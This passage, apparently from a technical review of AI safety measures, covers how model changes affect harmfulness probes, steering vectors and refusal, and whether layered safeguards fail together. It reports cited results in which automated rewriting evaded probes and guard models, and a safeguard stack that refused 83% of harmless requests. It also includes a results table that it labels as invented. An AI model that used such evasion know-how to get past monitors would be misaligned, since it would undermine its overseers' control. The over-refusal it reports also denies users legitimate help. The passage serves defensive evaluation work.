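3. **Refusal rate:** count refusals separately for the three kinds of request.
4. **Steering effect:** add the harmfulness direction to harmless requests and count how many the model then refuses. Do this with the old direction and with one recomputed on the changed model.

The false-positive rate catches the threshold errors that, as Shire and Kim found, AUROC misses.

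The results in this table are invented. In every row, the model refuses 2% of harmless requests without steering.

| Invented result | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused, old direction | Harmless requests refused, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Erasure | 0.51 | 0.53 | 20% | 4% | 5% |
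| Drift | 0.58 | 0.94 | 93% | 12% | 88% |
| Disconnection | 0.94 | 0.95 | 25% | 5% | 6% |

In the erasure row, neither probe does much better than guessing, and the recomputed direction is mostly noise. The developer should try nonlinear probes and other layers before concluding that the signal is gone. If those also fail, adjusting the monitor at that layer will not help, and the developer has to undo the change or retrain the model.

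The drift row shows a model that still refuses harmful requests, so testing only its answers would reveal nothing wrong. But the old monitor and steering vector have stopped working, and refitting both solves the problem.

In the disconnection row, the monitoring probe still works, but the model no longer refuses harmful requests. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction doesn't trigger a refusal either, so the fault lies in how later layers use the harmfulness signal. Steering along the refusal direction would show whether those layers can still produce a refusal. Until the model is repaired, the developer could use the probe to block harmful requests.

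Because the outcome can differ between layers and tokens, the developer should measure both where the monitor reads and just before the answer.

### How a refitted probe can mislead

A refitted probe can seem to find a signal that isn't there. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 1,000 training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only its score on held-out examples is informative. As a check, the developer can train another probe on shuffled labels, which should score about 0.5 on the same held-out set.

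Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't help if they share a misleading cue with the training data. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested two probes on the chat model Vicuna-7B. The early-layer probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for distinguishing two collections of harmless text was 0.87. It was mostly detecting the text's topic or source, and that cue could remain after the harmfulness signal was gone.

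A probe that detects plain harmful requests may still fail under attack. The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on plain requests and blocked 89 of 100 harmful ones, but it blocked none of 300 requests that an automated search had rewritten to evade it. The probe also blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the benchmark, although Alotaibi and Ahmed had set its threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

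The gap between the scores of a frozen and a refitted probe doesn't measure drift precisely. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model learned coding by reinforcement learning. A probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting thus recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 drop, but the paper warns that this comparison can't show how much of the drop came from rotation and how much from lost information. For example, a refitted probe could make up for lost information by using a new cue.

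### Comparing the designs

The simplest way to protect probes and steering vectors is to finish changing the model before fitting them. Duan's results with retrained probes suggest that the signal will usually still be detectable. After a small later update, realignment or a new threshold may be enough, but every larger update requires fitting and testing again. This order also does not protect refusal, because refusal is part of the model being changed.

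Developers need to protect refusal during training. Including refusals in the retain data helps, though it only partly restored refusal in the narrow unlearning experiments. Developers can also add pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject, but this requires a set of harmful examples, and those closest to the forget set may work against the unlearning.

The training data can also make harmful concepts easier to isolate. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* uses examples to teach models to identify any unsafe concept in a request before deciding how to answer. This made later linear interventions better at stopping jailbreaks, and the models still did well at maths and coding. However, a concept that is easier to isolate might also be easier to remove by accident. The paper also argues that, outside simple linear settings, no intervention can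 erase harmful concepts without making the model somewhat less useful.

Constraining the important directions, as ProCon does, takes less data, but it can hinder learning of the new task, and the developer has to know which directions matter. In Goyal and Daumé's results, a method that protected the refusal direction still weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Making two steering directions perpendicular also often fails to prevent side effects. One reason, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that behaviours can share other dimensions, so an intervention on one behaviour can still affect another.

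Removing a model's ability to generate harmful content while keeping its ability to recognise it avoids much of the conflict between safety measures. The pruning experiments came closest to this, but Llama began to misjudge many harmless requests as harmful, and further training restored much of the removed ability.

Measures that act on different abilities can strengthen each other. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to models trained on filtered data. The combination resisted attacks that used examples in the prompt or changes to activations better than filtering alone did, and the two performed comparably on the other tests.

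A separate text classifier doesn't depend on the guarded model's activations. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, an eight-billion-parameter guard model blocked 96% to 98% of harmful prompts in each of three forms, and the rates were identical whether it guarded Vicuna or Llama 2. However, a text classifier takes more compute to run than a probe and can't detect anything that isn't evident from the text, such as information that is present in a model's activations but hidden in its output. The classifier also has internal representations, so compressing or fine-tuning it raises the same problems.

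### Do layered defences fail together?

Combining a text classifier with probes and refusal should help if each catches what the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains the appeal of such layering, but its arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. If two layers miss attacks at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

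If two safety layers each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% of attacks when the correlation ρ between their failures on the same prompts is 0, but 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

Safety layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers have nothing in common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an older result by Eckhardt and Lee that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Suppose two layers both stop every attack in the easy half of a test set, and each independently misses 20% of the hard half. Each layer misses 10% of all attacks, but 2% get past both, twice the 1% that independence would predict.

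Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the requests explained much of the overlap in failures among a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. The safeguards' failures were far from independent, but two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a similar correlation, 0.62, so the experiment gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness particular to that pair.

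Without the guard model, the combined safeguards let attacks succeed 57% of the time. This was worse than the 47% predicted from their individual results, but better than the 65% that the best of them allowed alone. Adding the guard model reduced the rate to 2%, about the same as the 3% it allowed alone. The guard model was less effective when a language model rewrote the requests instead. That attack got 19% of requests past it with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

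Layering safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8% of the benchmark's 100 harmless requests. Combining the results for individual safeguards gave a predicted refusal rate of 60% for the full stack, but the actual rate was 83%. Twenty-three requests got through every safeguard individually and were refused only when all seven ran together. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the system instructions, which can cause refusals that neither causes alone. A developer therefore has to test the whole system, as users will encounter it, with both attacks and harmless requests.
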